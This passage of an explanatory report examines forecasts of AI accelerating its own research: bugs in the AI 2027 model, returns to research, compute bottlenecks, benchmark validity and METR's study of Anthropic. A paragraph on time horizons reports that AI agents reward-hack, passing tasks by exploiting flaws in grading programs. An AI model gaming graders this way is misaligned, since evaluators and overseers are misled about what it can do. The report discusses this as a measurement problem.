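titotal found a plain mistake by running the model backwards. If its equations describe how AI speeds up research, they should give sensible values for the recent past. Instead they implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66 per cent faster than in 2022. Jurkovic himself had guessed that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3 to 30 per cent faster than it would have been without them.

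The cause was a bug in how the code filled in the years between the present and the arrival of superhuman coders. Lifland's research multiplier was about 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end. The code took the geometric mean of those numbers for the halfway point:

$$\sqrt{1.1 \times 8.5} \approx 3.06$$

Lifland had meant to apply the formula to the extra speed alone, 0.1 at the start and 7.5 at the end, and then add the 1 back:

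$$1 + \sqrt{0.1 \times 7.5} \approx 1.87$$

With computing power included, overall progress at the halfway point should have been about 1.4 times as fast as in 2024, but the code made it twice as fast. When run backwards in time, the published version also gave multipliers below 1, which would mean that AI tools had once slowed research down. Fixing the bug moved the median forecast about nine months later. Lifland took responsibility for the bug and agreed that the group should have checked more carefully what its model implied about the past.

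titotal had also found that the forecasters' superexponential curve, once AI's effect on research was included, matched METR's past data badly. With the bug fixed, the match became much better. The AI Futures Project admitted that this was partly luck, because nobody had checked the fit before publication. The steady-doubling curve now looked worse for the earliest AI systems, but the group had expected that, having assumed a faster pace than the long-run average. It also argued against giving the past fit too much weight, since the data come from a few noisy measurements on three combined sets of tasks. Zvi went further and said that a curve meant to describe a future acceleration need not fit the past at all. But the check on the past exposed a real bug, which is a good reason to run one even with poor data.

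The forecasters made another mistake in a footnote, where they suggested that the trend was more superexponential than it looked because companies now released new AI systems sooner after training them. titotal showed that this implies the opposite. Suppose that a company releases two systems 24 months apart, the first 7 months after finishing it and the second 1 month after. The company finished them 30 months apart, so progress was slower than the release dates suggest. Zvi agreed, and Lifland dropped the argument.

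The second method had its own inconsistency. To estimate how long AI would need to master large codebases, Lifland assumed that the time horizon would by then be doubling every three months. But titotal calculated that in the superexponential runs, the doubling time would already have fallen to about 1.2 months. The AI Futures Project conceded that titotal might be right.

### Presentation

The best-known complaint was about a graph on the *AI 2027* website, which showed a steep curve passing through METR's data. Its caption described doublings that got 15 per cent easier each time, although the model used 10 per cent. The graph placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out the two oldest AI systems, GPT-2 and GPT-3. More importantly, Lifland had drawn the curve to give a rough idea of the scenario, rather than generating it with the forecasting model. Kokotajlo and his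 co-author Scott Alexander then shared versions of the graph with newer AI systems added, as modest evidence for their forecast.

The AI Futures Project apologised, corrected the website and later found another bug in the curve. The graph had no effect on the forecast dates. The group maintained that the mistake had made its case look weaker, because the real model had predicted slower growth in 2025 than the graph showed, so the new results would have stood out more against the real prediction. That may be true, but results above a model's central prediction suggest that progress was faster than the model predicted, which doesn't confirm the model. As the group itself noted, such results also provide little evidence about whether each doubling was taking less time than the last.

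titotal made a similar complaint about RE-Bench. The write-up fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores to predict when AI would reach 1.5, roughly the level of the best humans. The simulation never used the result. Each forecaster supplied a range of dates by hand, and Jurkovic's was mostly earlier than the fitted curve suggested. The curve itself also depended on a guess. When titotal let the data choose its upper limit, it levelled off near the score that AI had already reached. The forecasters had instead assumed a limit of about 2.

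They defended the guess because some people had already scored far above the AI systems of the time. They also pointed out that the write-up had listed each forecaster's dates, and titotal withdrew a claim that it had left them out. But they clarified the text and conceded that the RE-Bench step had little point. Zvi saw nothing wrong with using a calculation to inform a judgement, as long as readers know it was used that way.

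The word "exponential" also misled some readers. In the runs with steady doublings, AI still sped up research, so the horizon grew faster than exponentially over time. The forecasters added a note explaining this and a warning that the whole forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement. The warning addresses titotal's broader worry that casual readers would mistake the code and graphs for rigorous science.

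### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project based its next model, the AI Futures Model of December 2025, on the first method and abandoned RE-Bench. In its response to titotal, written shortly before the release, the group explained that users could still add a gap between reaching the required time horizon and automating coding, but only as a single quantity. This replaces the separate guesses about codebases, feedback and specialisation. *Comments on AI 2027* had objected that such lists are unreliable because people discover new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. A single gap doesn't solve that problem, but it makes the guess easier to see and change.

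The new model ties the time horizon to "effective compute", the amount of computing power that developers would need to train an equally capable AI system with the methods of a reference year. Better algorithms therefore raise effective compute even if the stock of chips stays the same. Each doubling of the horizon takes a certain multiplication of effective compute, and in the median case each takes 8 per cent less than the last on a logarithmic scale. If the first doubling took a threefold increase, for example, infinitely many would take

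$$\frac{1}{1-0.92} = 12.5$$

threefold increases, or about 900,000 times as much effective compute. How long that takes depends on how fast chips and algorithms improve, which the model works out separately. It also tracks how well AI chooses experiments, apart from how well it codes.

Several of titotal's objections led to changes. Simulations now begin in 2012, so readers can compare them with the past, and a web application lets readers change the inputs. The group also used estimates of past speed-ups to choose the equations for automated research. titotal's main objection still stands, however, because the new model keeps the same family of functions, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. Lifland tried other functions and found none that was comparably simple and matched his intuitions better. His intuition suggested 0.7 for long tasks, but he chose 0.92, partly because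 0.7 fitted the past data badly.

The model includes two separate reasons for acceleration, that long tasks get easier and that AI speeds up research. Zvi thought anyone examining it closely should ask whether it was right to combine them, a question the redesign doesn't settle either. titotal suspected that the forecasters were counting some of the same progress twice.

The new model does treat diminishing returns to research more carefully, continuing a change that Lifland began in May 2025 after another critic, Peter Johnson, prompted him. In the original version, AI's effect on research grew along a preset path. The May version calculated it from labour and computing power, and assumed that each further gain needed a doubling of all the research done so far. According to Lifland and Jurkovic's published list of changes, this delayed the median of the time-horizon method by 13 months,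 a larger effect than that of the bug titotal found.

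## Diminishing returns and compute bottlenecks

Diminishing returns matter so much to these forecasts because AI progress can feed on itself only if AI gets better at research faster than research gets harder. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues turn that comparison into a condition with three measurable parts and try to measure them.

### The condition

Progress accelerates by itself if the direct effect of existing algorithms on later research and the effect that runs through AI capability, both measured as elasticities, add up to more than 1. In Jones's equation, the direct effect is $1-\beta$. The effect that runs through AI has three links. When efficiency rises by 1 per cent, AI capability rises by $s$ per cent. When capability rises by 1 per cent, research effort rises by $u$ per cent, and when effort rises by 1 per cent, the rate of discovery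 rises by $\lambda$ per cent. The condition is therefore

$$(1-\beta) + \lambda u s > 1$$

which rearranges to

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} \times u \times s > 1$$

The fraction is the returns to research. Under the assumptions of the basic growth equation, $u \times s$ equals 1, because doubling the efficiency of AI doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Cunningham and colleagues do not fix a value for $u \times s$, because humans still do much of the research and nobody knows how much a more capable AI system adds to it.

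The rearranged version depends on the strong assumption that human work, AI work and experiments belong to a single pool of research effort and are all subject to the same diminishing returns. With this assumption, Cunningham and colleagues can use the record of human research to predict what AI research will achieve, but this kind of inference is open to the Lucas critique.

### A threshold of 15 per cent

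Cunningham and colleagues set the returns to research at 1. When growth is steady, the returns equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort, and they took both efficiency and effort to triple each year. They drew the efficiency figure from a 2024 study of pretraining, the stage in which an AI system learns from a huge body of text, and the effort figure from the growth of staff and computing power at AI companies.

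To find $s$, they measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and compared scores with the computing power used in training. The score rises by about 6.5 points each time computing power grows by a factor of $e$ (about 2.72), or about 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that doubling efficiency adds the same amount.

They had "almost no evidence" for the value of $u$, which on this scale is the proportional rise in research effort per ECI point, so they calculated how large it would have to be. The required value is $1/6.5$, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point raises research effort by about 15 per cent. A doubling of efficiency then adds 4.5 points, which double the effort, just enough to offset the growing difficulty. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15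 per cent more productive.

The past gives a lower figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding tool, Claude Code. Studies at that time had not established that AI made engineers any faster. By 2026, Anthropic employees were reporting a fourfold uplift in the system card (the technical report that accompanies a new AI system) for Claude Mythos Preview. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is

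$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

or 9 per cent per point. The product of the three terms is then about 0.56, so the feedback loop would have to be 1.8 times as strong to sustain itself. To average 15 per cent per point, the uplift would have had to be more than ninefold.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true uplift was twofold, each point added only 4.4 per cent. They also note that research output rises by less than the speed of human tasks, because labour is only one input. Both corrections would put the loop further below the threshold.

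But the averaging could hide a stronger loop. If the first 8 of the 16 points had added nothing and the last 8 had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of those 8 would have added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over the past therefore can't show how strong the loop is now. In a METR (2026) note, two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

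### How uncertain the returns are

Estimating the returns to research requires only two growth rates, but researchers disagree about one of them, the growth rate of efficiency.

Suppose that staff numbers grow 2.5-fold a year and chips 3.3-fold, both in line with published estimates. Give staff one third of the weight and chips two thirds. These weights are illustrative, because AI companies don't publish how they divide their research spending. Research effort then grows at a continuous rate of

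$$\tfrac{1}{3}\ln 2.5 + \tfrac{2}{3}\ln 3.3 \approx 1.10$$

which is almost exactly a tripling each year. The table divides four published growth rates for efficiency by this figure. The first two cover only pretraining, and the others cover all the methods used to build an AI system.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Returns to research | Gain per ECI point needed | Strength of the loop if each point adds 9 per cent |
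|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18 per cent | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15 per cent | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 14 per cent | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7 per cent | 1.2 |

If only this estimate changes, to its highest value, the loop already sustains itself. A forecaster who reports only that 9 is less than 15 therefore leaves out the largest source of uncertainty.

The last row may be unreliable. If efficiency grew tenfold a year and each 2.72-fold gain added 6.5 points, better algorithms alone would add about 15 ECI points a year. Claude took more than a year to gain 16 points between 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, even though training runs were probably growing too. Either efficiency grew more slowly than tenfold a year or each gain added less to capability, and either would weaken the loop.

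Cunningham and colleagues also warn that the ratio of growth rates equals the returns only while growth is steady, and growth may no longer be steady. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If that means research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, a ratio based on older data is out of date.

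### Estimates from other fields

The best-known evidence that research gets harder comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists. Their figures for computer chips imply returns of about 5. They also studied crops, which suit comparisons over time because an ear of corn is much the same product as it was fifty years ago. New Things Under the Sun's *Innovation (mostly) Gets Harder* reports that research effort on corn and soybeans rose 6-fold or more than 20-fold, depending on how broadly one counts it, while yields kept growing at the same pace. For cotton and wheat, there were long periods when both effort and yield growth stayed roughly constant.

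If a crop's yield doubles while research effort rises sixfold, the returns to research are about 0.4, less than a tenth of the figure for chips. Forecasters therefore can't determine from the economic record as a whole whether the returns to AI research will be above or below 1.

Cunningham and colleagues cite Bloom and colleagues' results as evidence that the direct effect of old ideas on new ones is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to chips. This direct effect is $1-\beta$, whereas the returns are $\lambda/\beta$. One can be below 1 while the other is above it, which can make the results seem contradictory. For example, if $\lambda$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.4, the direct effect is 0.6 and the returns are 1.25. A direct effect below 1 therefore does not determine what happens if better algorithms supply more researchers.

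Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) and Eth and Davidson (2025) estimated the same quantities for software. According to Cunningham and colleagues, both found that existing algorithms do not sustain acceleration without a further feedback loop. Whitfill and Wu (2025) add in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho considered returns above 1 possible, but that their evidence was imperfect and varied by type of software.

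The economist Teresa Fort and her colleagues have questioned whether ideas are getting harder to find. According to EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, they used more than four decades of data on American firms to separate two steps, from research spending to ideas and from ideas to firm growth. A measure that combines the steps can fall even if researchers find as many ideas per dollar as before. Crop yields and chip density are more direct measures of research output than firm growth, so the objection applies less strongly to them.

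### Algorithms that need bigger computers

Some of the past gains in AI efficiency might not have happened if the stock of chips had stayed fixed. Each time researchers got larger computers, they could look for methods that work only at the new scale, and nobody had yet found the easiest ones. For example, Epoch AI estimated that efficiency at image recognition doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI, which held capability fixed, found a doubling time of 16 months. Using the longer time lowers an estimated return of 3 to about 1.7.

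Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap for language models. Their estimate of progress in pretraining was 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of the largest AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case, in which AI capability depends on efficiency $A$ and training compute $T$ as

$$\text{capability} = \min(A, T) \times T$$

As long as $A$ is below $T$, better algorithms make AI more capable. Once $A$ passes $T$, further improvements have no effect until somebody buys more chips. An intelligence explosion driven by software alone would stop at a capability of $T^2$, however high the returns to research had been.

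They reply that researchers may have looked for methods that suit large computers because they expected to have them. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for better ways to use small training runs, as university laboratories already do. We can't tell from past research how many such methods exist, because the leading companies have had little reason to look for them.

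### Substitutes and complements

Even excellent AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Whether a shortage of chips holds them back depends on how well labour can replace computing power in research. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$ (sigma), which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If $\sigma$ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a company short of chips can make up for it by designing fewer and better experiments. If $\sigma$ is below 1, they are complements, and adding labour without adding chips eventually does little to speed up research.

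With equal weights on computing power $K$ and labour $L$, the usual formula for research effort is

$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

At $\sigma = 1$, where an exponent would require division by zero, it becomes $\sqrt{KL}$. In the table, both inputs start at 1, and computing power stays at 1 while AI multiplies the labour.

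| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With a million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | about 250,000 | none |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.83 | 6 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |

The 0.83 row corresponds to a graph in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which applies the formula to AI research. The inputs are complements at this value, so growth on a fixed stock of chips must eventually hit a ceiling, but research can first become up to 32 times as productive. At 0.5, however, a million AI researchers achieve hardly more than a hundred.

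The ceiling also depends on the equal weights, which imply that labour and computing power limit research about equally at the start. At an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling is 1 divided by the weight on computing power, so a weight of one tenth would allow a tenfold speed-up instead of a doubling. If an AI company had all its present chips but only one researcher, who thought ten times more slowly than a normal one, equal weights would imply that a billion brilliant colleagues could at most double his output, which is implausible. A modeller who places equal weights on today's quantities therefore needs evidence that today's companies are not also, to some degree, short of labour relative to their chips.

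Whether acceleration can sustain itself depends on how $\sigma$ compares with 1. Whitfill and Wu consider the case where AI can fully replace human researchers while the number of chips stays fixed. If $\sigma$ is above 1, computing power is no obstacle in the long run, and the old condition that $\lambda$ must be larger than $\beta$ applies. If $\sigma$ is exactly 1, only the labour component of research effort grows, so labour's weight times $\lambda$ must be larger than $\beta$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.4$ and equal weights for labour and computing power, progress would accelerate in the first case but not in the second, where labour's weight times $\lambda$ is only 0.25.

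If $\sigma$ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling. Progress can then accelerate only if $\beta$ is negative, meaning each discovery makes the next one easier in proportional terms. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then already be enough for an explosion.

### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure $\sigma$. They collected figures on staff, wages, computing power and its rental price for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Over that period computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have shifted their spending towards computing power.

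In the baseline analysis, a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of computing power went with about 2.6 per cent more computing power per employee. This elasticity implies that limited computing power would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

But the best AI systems were also getting larger. If researchers must test ideas on systems of nearly the same size, their progress depends on how many large experiments they can run, rather than on raw computing power. Each experiment became more expensive even as computing power became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu accounted for the size of training runs, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

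Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right. Adding the size of training runs changed the answer, which counts against the baseline, because the answer shouldn't have changed if the baseline were correct. But the other version relies on worse data. They had no figures for research computing power, so they assumed that it was always one third of what each company used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the assumption could make the estimate badly wrong.

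Their assumption about OpenAI soon looked doubtful. Epoch AI later estimated that 90 per cent of the company's research and development computing power in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one rather than the assumed one to three. A wrong ratio does not affect the estimate of $\sigma$ if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

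The dispute depends partly on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If they can extrapolate reliably from tests a thousandth of the full size, they can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu treat this advantage as fixed, in which case it doesn't affect the conclusion. If AI systems are better than humans at designing small tests and extrapolating from them, the advantage would grow as their abilities improved, and compute would limit research less. More efficient algorithms alone would not have this effect, because companies would also use them to train larger AI systems.

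All these calculations hold computing power fixed. But a company whose AI systems improve can earn more and buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to their condition, using the method of Davidson and colleagues, and find that it can push the total above 1 when the research loop alone falls short. They expect the economic loop to work more slowly than the research loop. It can also run into obstacles outside research, such as local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

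### Easy improvements run out

If AI is much better at some kinds of research than others, progress can speed up for a while and then stop. Suppose training an AI system requires two processes that each use one unit of computing power. If AI makes the first a thousand times more efficient and cannot improve the second, the total falls from 2 units to 1.001, so overall efficiency only about doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. A forecaster who measured the feedback loop during a spurt would find it strong, but would be wrong to extrapolate far from that result.

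Cunningham and Shetty's *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) suggests that the easy improvements are in prompts and the software around an AI system. AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) can try many such changes cheaply because they find out quickly whether each one works. In pretraining, learning whether a change will work at full scale takes a lot of time and money, so success depends more on careful thought.

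An experiment by METR supports this picture. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train in the least time. From interviews with contributors, METR estimated that each 1 per cent of extra speed costs about 2,500 dollars in human labour. Agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but made hardly any further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. The result comes from a single run on one task, which people had already been optimising for some time, but it is still useful evidence because an explosion requires AI agents to keep finding improvements after the cheap ones are gone.

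More agents may not help much either. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argues that running many agents in parallel solves problems faster, but that the gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may level off. This would mean a low $\lambda$ in Jones's equation. Naam compares experiments with about 100 agents to the larger gains that forecasts of an explosion assume. He also extrapolates both to a billion agents, but this is much weaker evidence because a small change in the fitted curve makes an enormous difference at that scale. He adds that better ways of dividing up research problems could change the result.

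The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI systems to improve at AI research as they did at mathematics, where they went from failing at four-digit addition to solving famous open problems in about three years. He thinks that AI research, like mathematics, rewards persistence and the ability to connect distant ideas, and that its results are easy to check. He estimates that an automated researcher that works ten times as fast as a human and never rests would do about 50 times as much work each week. In the formula above, 50 times the labour yields about 16 times the research effort if $\sigma$ is 2, but less than twice as much if $\sigma$ is 0.5. The comparison with mathematics is a good reason to expect a great deal of AI labour, but it doesn't show that this labour can do without more chips, because checking a proof rarely takes much computing power.

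### How far the loop is from sustaining itself

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated a growth model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. They also showed that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last, even though progress has accelerated. Their result makes an explosion less likely than if research were getting easier, but it doesn't rule one out, because chip research also became harder for decades and its returns were still far above 1.

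In an earlier essay, Naam made the stronger claim that, on the best current data, the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He argued that AI research faces diminishing returns at every step, and that AI systems still need frequent human help with real research tasks at OpenAI. He expects very rapid progress without a sudden explosion, but acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

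Naam's figure is much larger than the 1.8-fold gap that Cunningham and colleagues calculate. If the threshold is 1, a loop that must become 5 to 10 times as strong now has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. With Cunningham and colleagues' values for the other two terms, each ECI point would then add only 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort, for a total uplift of 1.3- to 1.6-fold over 16 points. Technical workers in a METR survey reported an uplift of 1.4- to 2-fold, and Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold uplift. The same equation therefore gives a result close to Naam's if the uplift is at the low end of the survey range.

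Naam did not use that conversion to reach his figure, but it suggests how much of the gap could come from uplift alone. Higher returns to research can move the result in the other direction. If returns are 2.1 instead of 1, a loop's strength rises from 0.2 to about 0.4, and the remaining gap shrinks from fivefold to less than 2.5-fold.

A loop below the threshold also has large effects. When companies keep adding staff and chips, feedback multiplies the steady growth in efficiency that those additions would otherwise produce by

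$$\frac{1}{1-S}$$

where $S$ is the strength of the loop. For Naam's range the multiplier is between 1.1 and 1.25. At 0.56, it is 2.3, and at 0.9 it is 10. Progress in this last case would be ten times as fast without being self-sustaining, since it would slow down if companies stopped adding inputs. Someone can therefore reject an intelligence explosion and still expect AI progress to become several times faster.

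*Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee, reports a similar figure from METR's later study of Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI systems on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. The post also reports the objection that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its capabilities. If the added computing power caused the acceleration, then the acceleration is not evidence that the loop can sustain itself without more chips.

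### Data

The data that AI systems learn from may be a bottleneck, as well as computing power and human judgement. Estimates of algorithmic progress don't always separate better methods from better data, and the researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most of this progress is in data. Cunningham and colleagues point out that some improvements in data, such as filtering poor text out of the training material, can be made only once. Other data may be easier to expand, including the practice tasks from which AI systems learn by trial and error. But a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues suggested that most algorithmic progress lets AI systems get more out of the same data, in which case data would be less of a constraint.

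Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports both sides of the argument. Tom Davidson of Forethought expects automated researchers to find ways for AI systems to learn from far less data, since humans already do. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo's cars needed. He also expects an AI system that can quickly learn many digital skills to have acquired a general method of learning, so that it would need only a small amount of human data to learn physical skills.

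Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks some of the necessary data doesn't exist yet, because much of the skill in designing experiments, running huge computer clusters or making chips is in people's heads. Even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, he expects that gathering enough recordings would take months and that the first attempt to learn from them would fail. He thinks delays like these could stretch an intelligence explosion over several more years.

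Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for leading AI companies, and he said experts are already in short supply. To train AI systems to resist malicious instructions, his company needs people skilled at such attacks, and only a limited number are available to hire. If a company tries to go too fast, he said, "you'll just produce slop". McIntyre has a commercial interest because he sells these environments, but he also sees the shortage first-hand.

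Reed's objection is strongest for skills that depend on experience that is private or slow to acquire. It is weaker for code and algorithms, where AI systems can generate problems, test their own answers and keep the ones that work. The most likely effect of a data shortage may therefore be uneven progress. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy, and only the narrow ones appear in their condition for accelerating efficiency. AI could then keep getting better at making AI more efficient while improving much more slowly at running a factory or a hospital.

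## Whether benchmarks and reported speed-ups measure research progress

The difference between narrow and broad capabilities also affects the numbers that forecasters put into a growth model. One input is research productivity, meaning how much faster a company finds improvements as its AI systems get better. Nobody has a direct measure of it, so forecasters use test scores, mostly on tasks that a computer can grade, and the opinions of people who use AI at work. If AI improves faster on gradeable tasks than at research, a model that treats the two as the same will predict too much acceleration.

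The newsletter *Understanding AI* points out that METR's tasks, like those in most benchmarks, are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, while much of what people do at work is none of these. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of programming problems from real open-source projects, and an AI system solves a problem if its code change passes a set of automatic tests. METR's *Notes*, a collection of rough research updates, reports that maintainers of such projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass. So an AI system that scores 80 per cent on the benchmark might produce usable work only 40 per cent of the time.

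This would matter little to a growth model if the usable share stayed at one half, because usable work would then double whenever the number of passes doubled, but the model could mislead if the share changed over time. METR's *Featured Research* finds some reassurance in nine benchmarks from fields such as mathematics, robotics and self-driving, where time horizons have grown at rates generally similar to the seven-month doubling in METR's original work on software. However, these are also benchmarks, so they don't directly measure whether the usable share is changing.

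In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted several curves to each of four capability measures and compared how well the curves predicted data held back from the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Developers train these models largely on problems whose answers a computer can check. The models' scores may therefore have accelerated more than their usefulness for research, where it can take months to confirm that an idea is good.

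### How the time horizon depends on a fitted curve

METR cannot observe a time horizon directly. It runs an AI system on tasks of known length, fits an S-shaped curve to the successes and failures, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. In a report on the public AI systems of early 2026, METR put the leading 50 per cent horizon at about 12 hours and the 80 per cent horizon at about an hour and a half, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. A standard curve through those two points is

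$$p(L) = \frac{1}{1+(L/12)^{2/3}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a human $L$ hours. It falls slowly, from 93 per cent at 15 minutes to 57 per cent at 8 hours and 39 per cent at 24 hours.

On such a flat curve, a small change in success rates changes the horizon a lot. If the AI system's success rate were five percentage points lower at every task length, the curve would cross 50 per cent at about 9 hours instead of 12. Statistical choices matter for the same reason. When METR corrected its modelling in March 2026, its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12, although the AI system's performance had not changed. If the horizon doubles every four months, the correction delays a forecast by only about a month.

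Sampling error is much larger. Ajeya Cotra of METR, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. That range spans more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress. METR had only 19 software tasks that it estimated would take a human more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably, so few tasks were hard enough to show its limit.

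The forecaster also has to choose a success rate. The 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours is eight times the 80 per cent horizon, so at the same doubling time, requiring 80 per cent success makes the forecast date a year later. METR finds that both horizons grow at about the same rate, so this choice affects the date much more than it affects the slope of the trend.

AI agents also sometimes inflate their scores by reward hacking, which means passing a task without doing it, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the grading program. On tasks longer than eight hours, METR judged at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes illegitimate. If the share were the same for tasks of every length, counting these successes as failures would lower a 12-hour horizon to a little under 7 hours. The effect would be smaller if agents cheat less on short tasks. Counting them all as failures may also understate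 the agents' ability, because some could have finished the task honestly.

METR has since published more evaluations of public AI systems. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

### METR's study of Anthropic

Even a perfect benchmark would not measure how much an AI system speeds up the company that built it. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to assess this, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased AI systems, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.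 According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and METR accepted free use of Anthropic's AI systems but no payment.

METR thought a substantial acceleration would be surprising in principle, because research gets harder and progress has depended on ever more computing power. But most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its AI systems on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They disagreed among themselves and said they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

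The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace.

Much of this evidence comes from AI systems that nobody outside Anthropic can test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased systems between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged, could still explain the released systems alone, but that the unreleased systems rule this out. Anthropic's earlier estimate, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7, and the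 newer data raised it to 1.9.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate also depends on the analysis, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative choices, and that it was 1.4 when METR included AI systems from all developers. METR suggested two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its systems were, or its systems may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

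The first explanation would weaken the result, since 1.9 is the ratio of new progress to old. If Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was 25 per cent faster than the scores suggest, the acceleration falls to about 1.5. Another reason for caution, which Naam gives in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, is that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with the leading companies. A company that is catching up can adopt methods others have already found, but it loses this advantage once it is in front.

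### What caused the acceleration

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but considered this very uncertain. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, the pace without AI would be about 1.2, so AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast. That slightly understates AI's total contribution, because AI tools were already helping before October 2025. METR thought that other causes probably played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025 and that AI's share had grown since.

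METR was confident that growth in Anthropic's training compute had not sped up enough to explain the change, though Anthropic may still be using more of it every year. The finding doesn't cover staff, spending on AI agents or the computing power that researchers use for experiments.

METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiments or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. The conclusion also does not settle the dispute about fixed computing power. Anthropic keeps adding chips, so its records might never show a shortage that would stop research if its number of chips were fixed.

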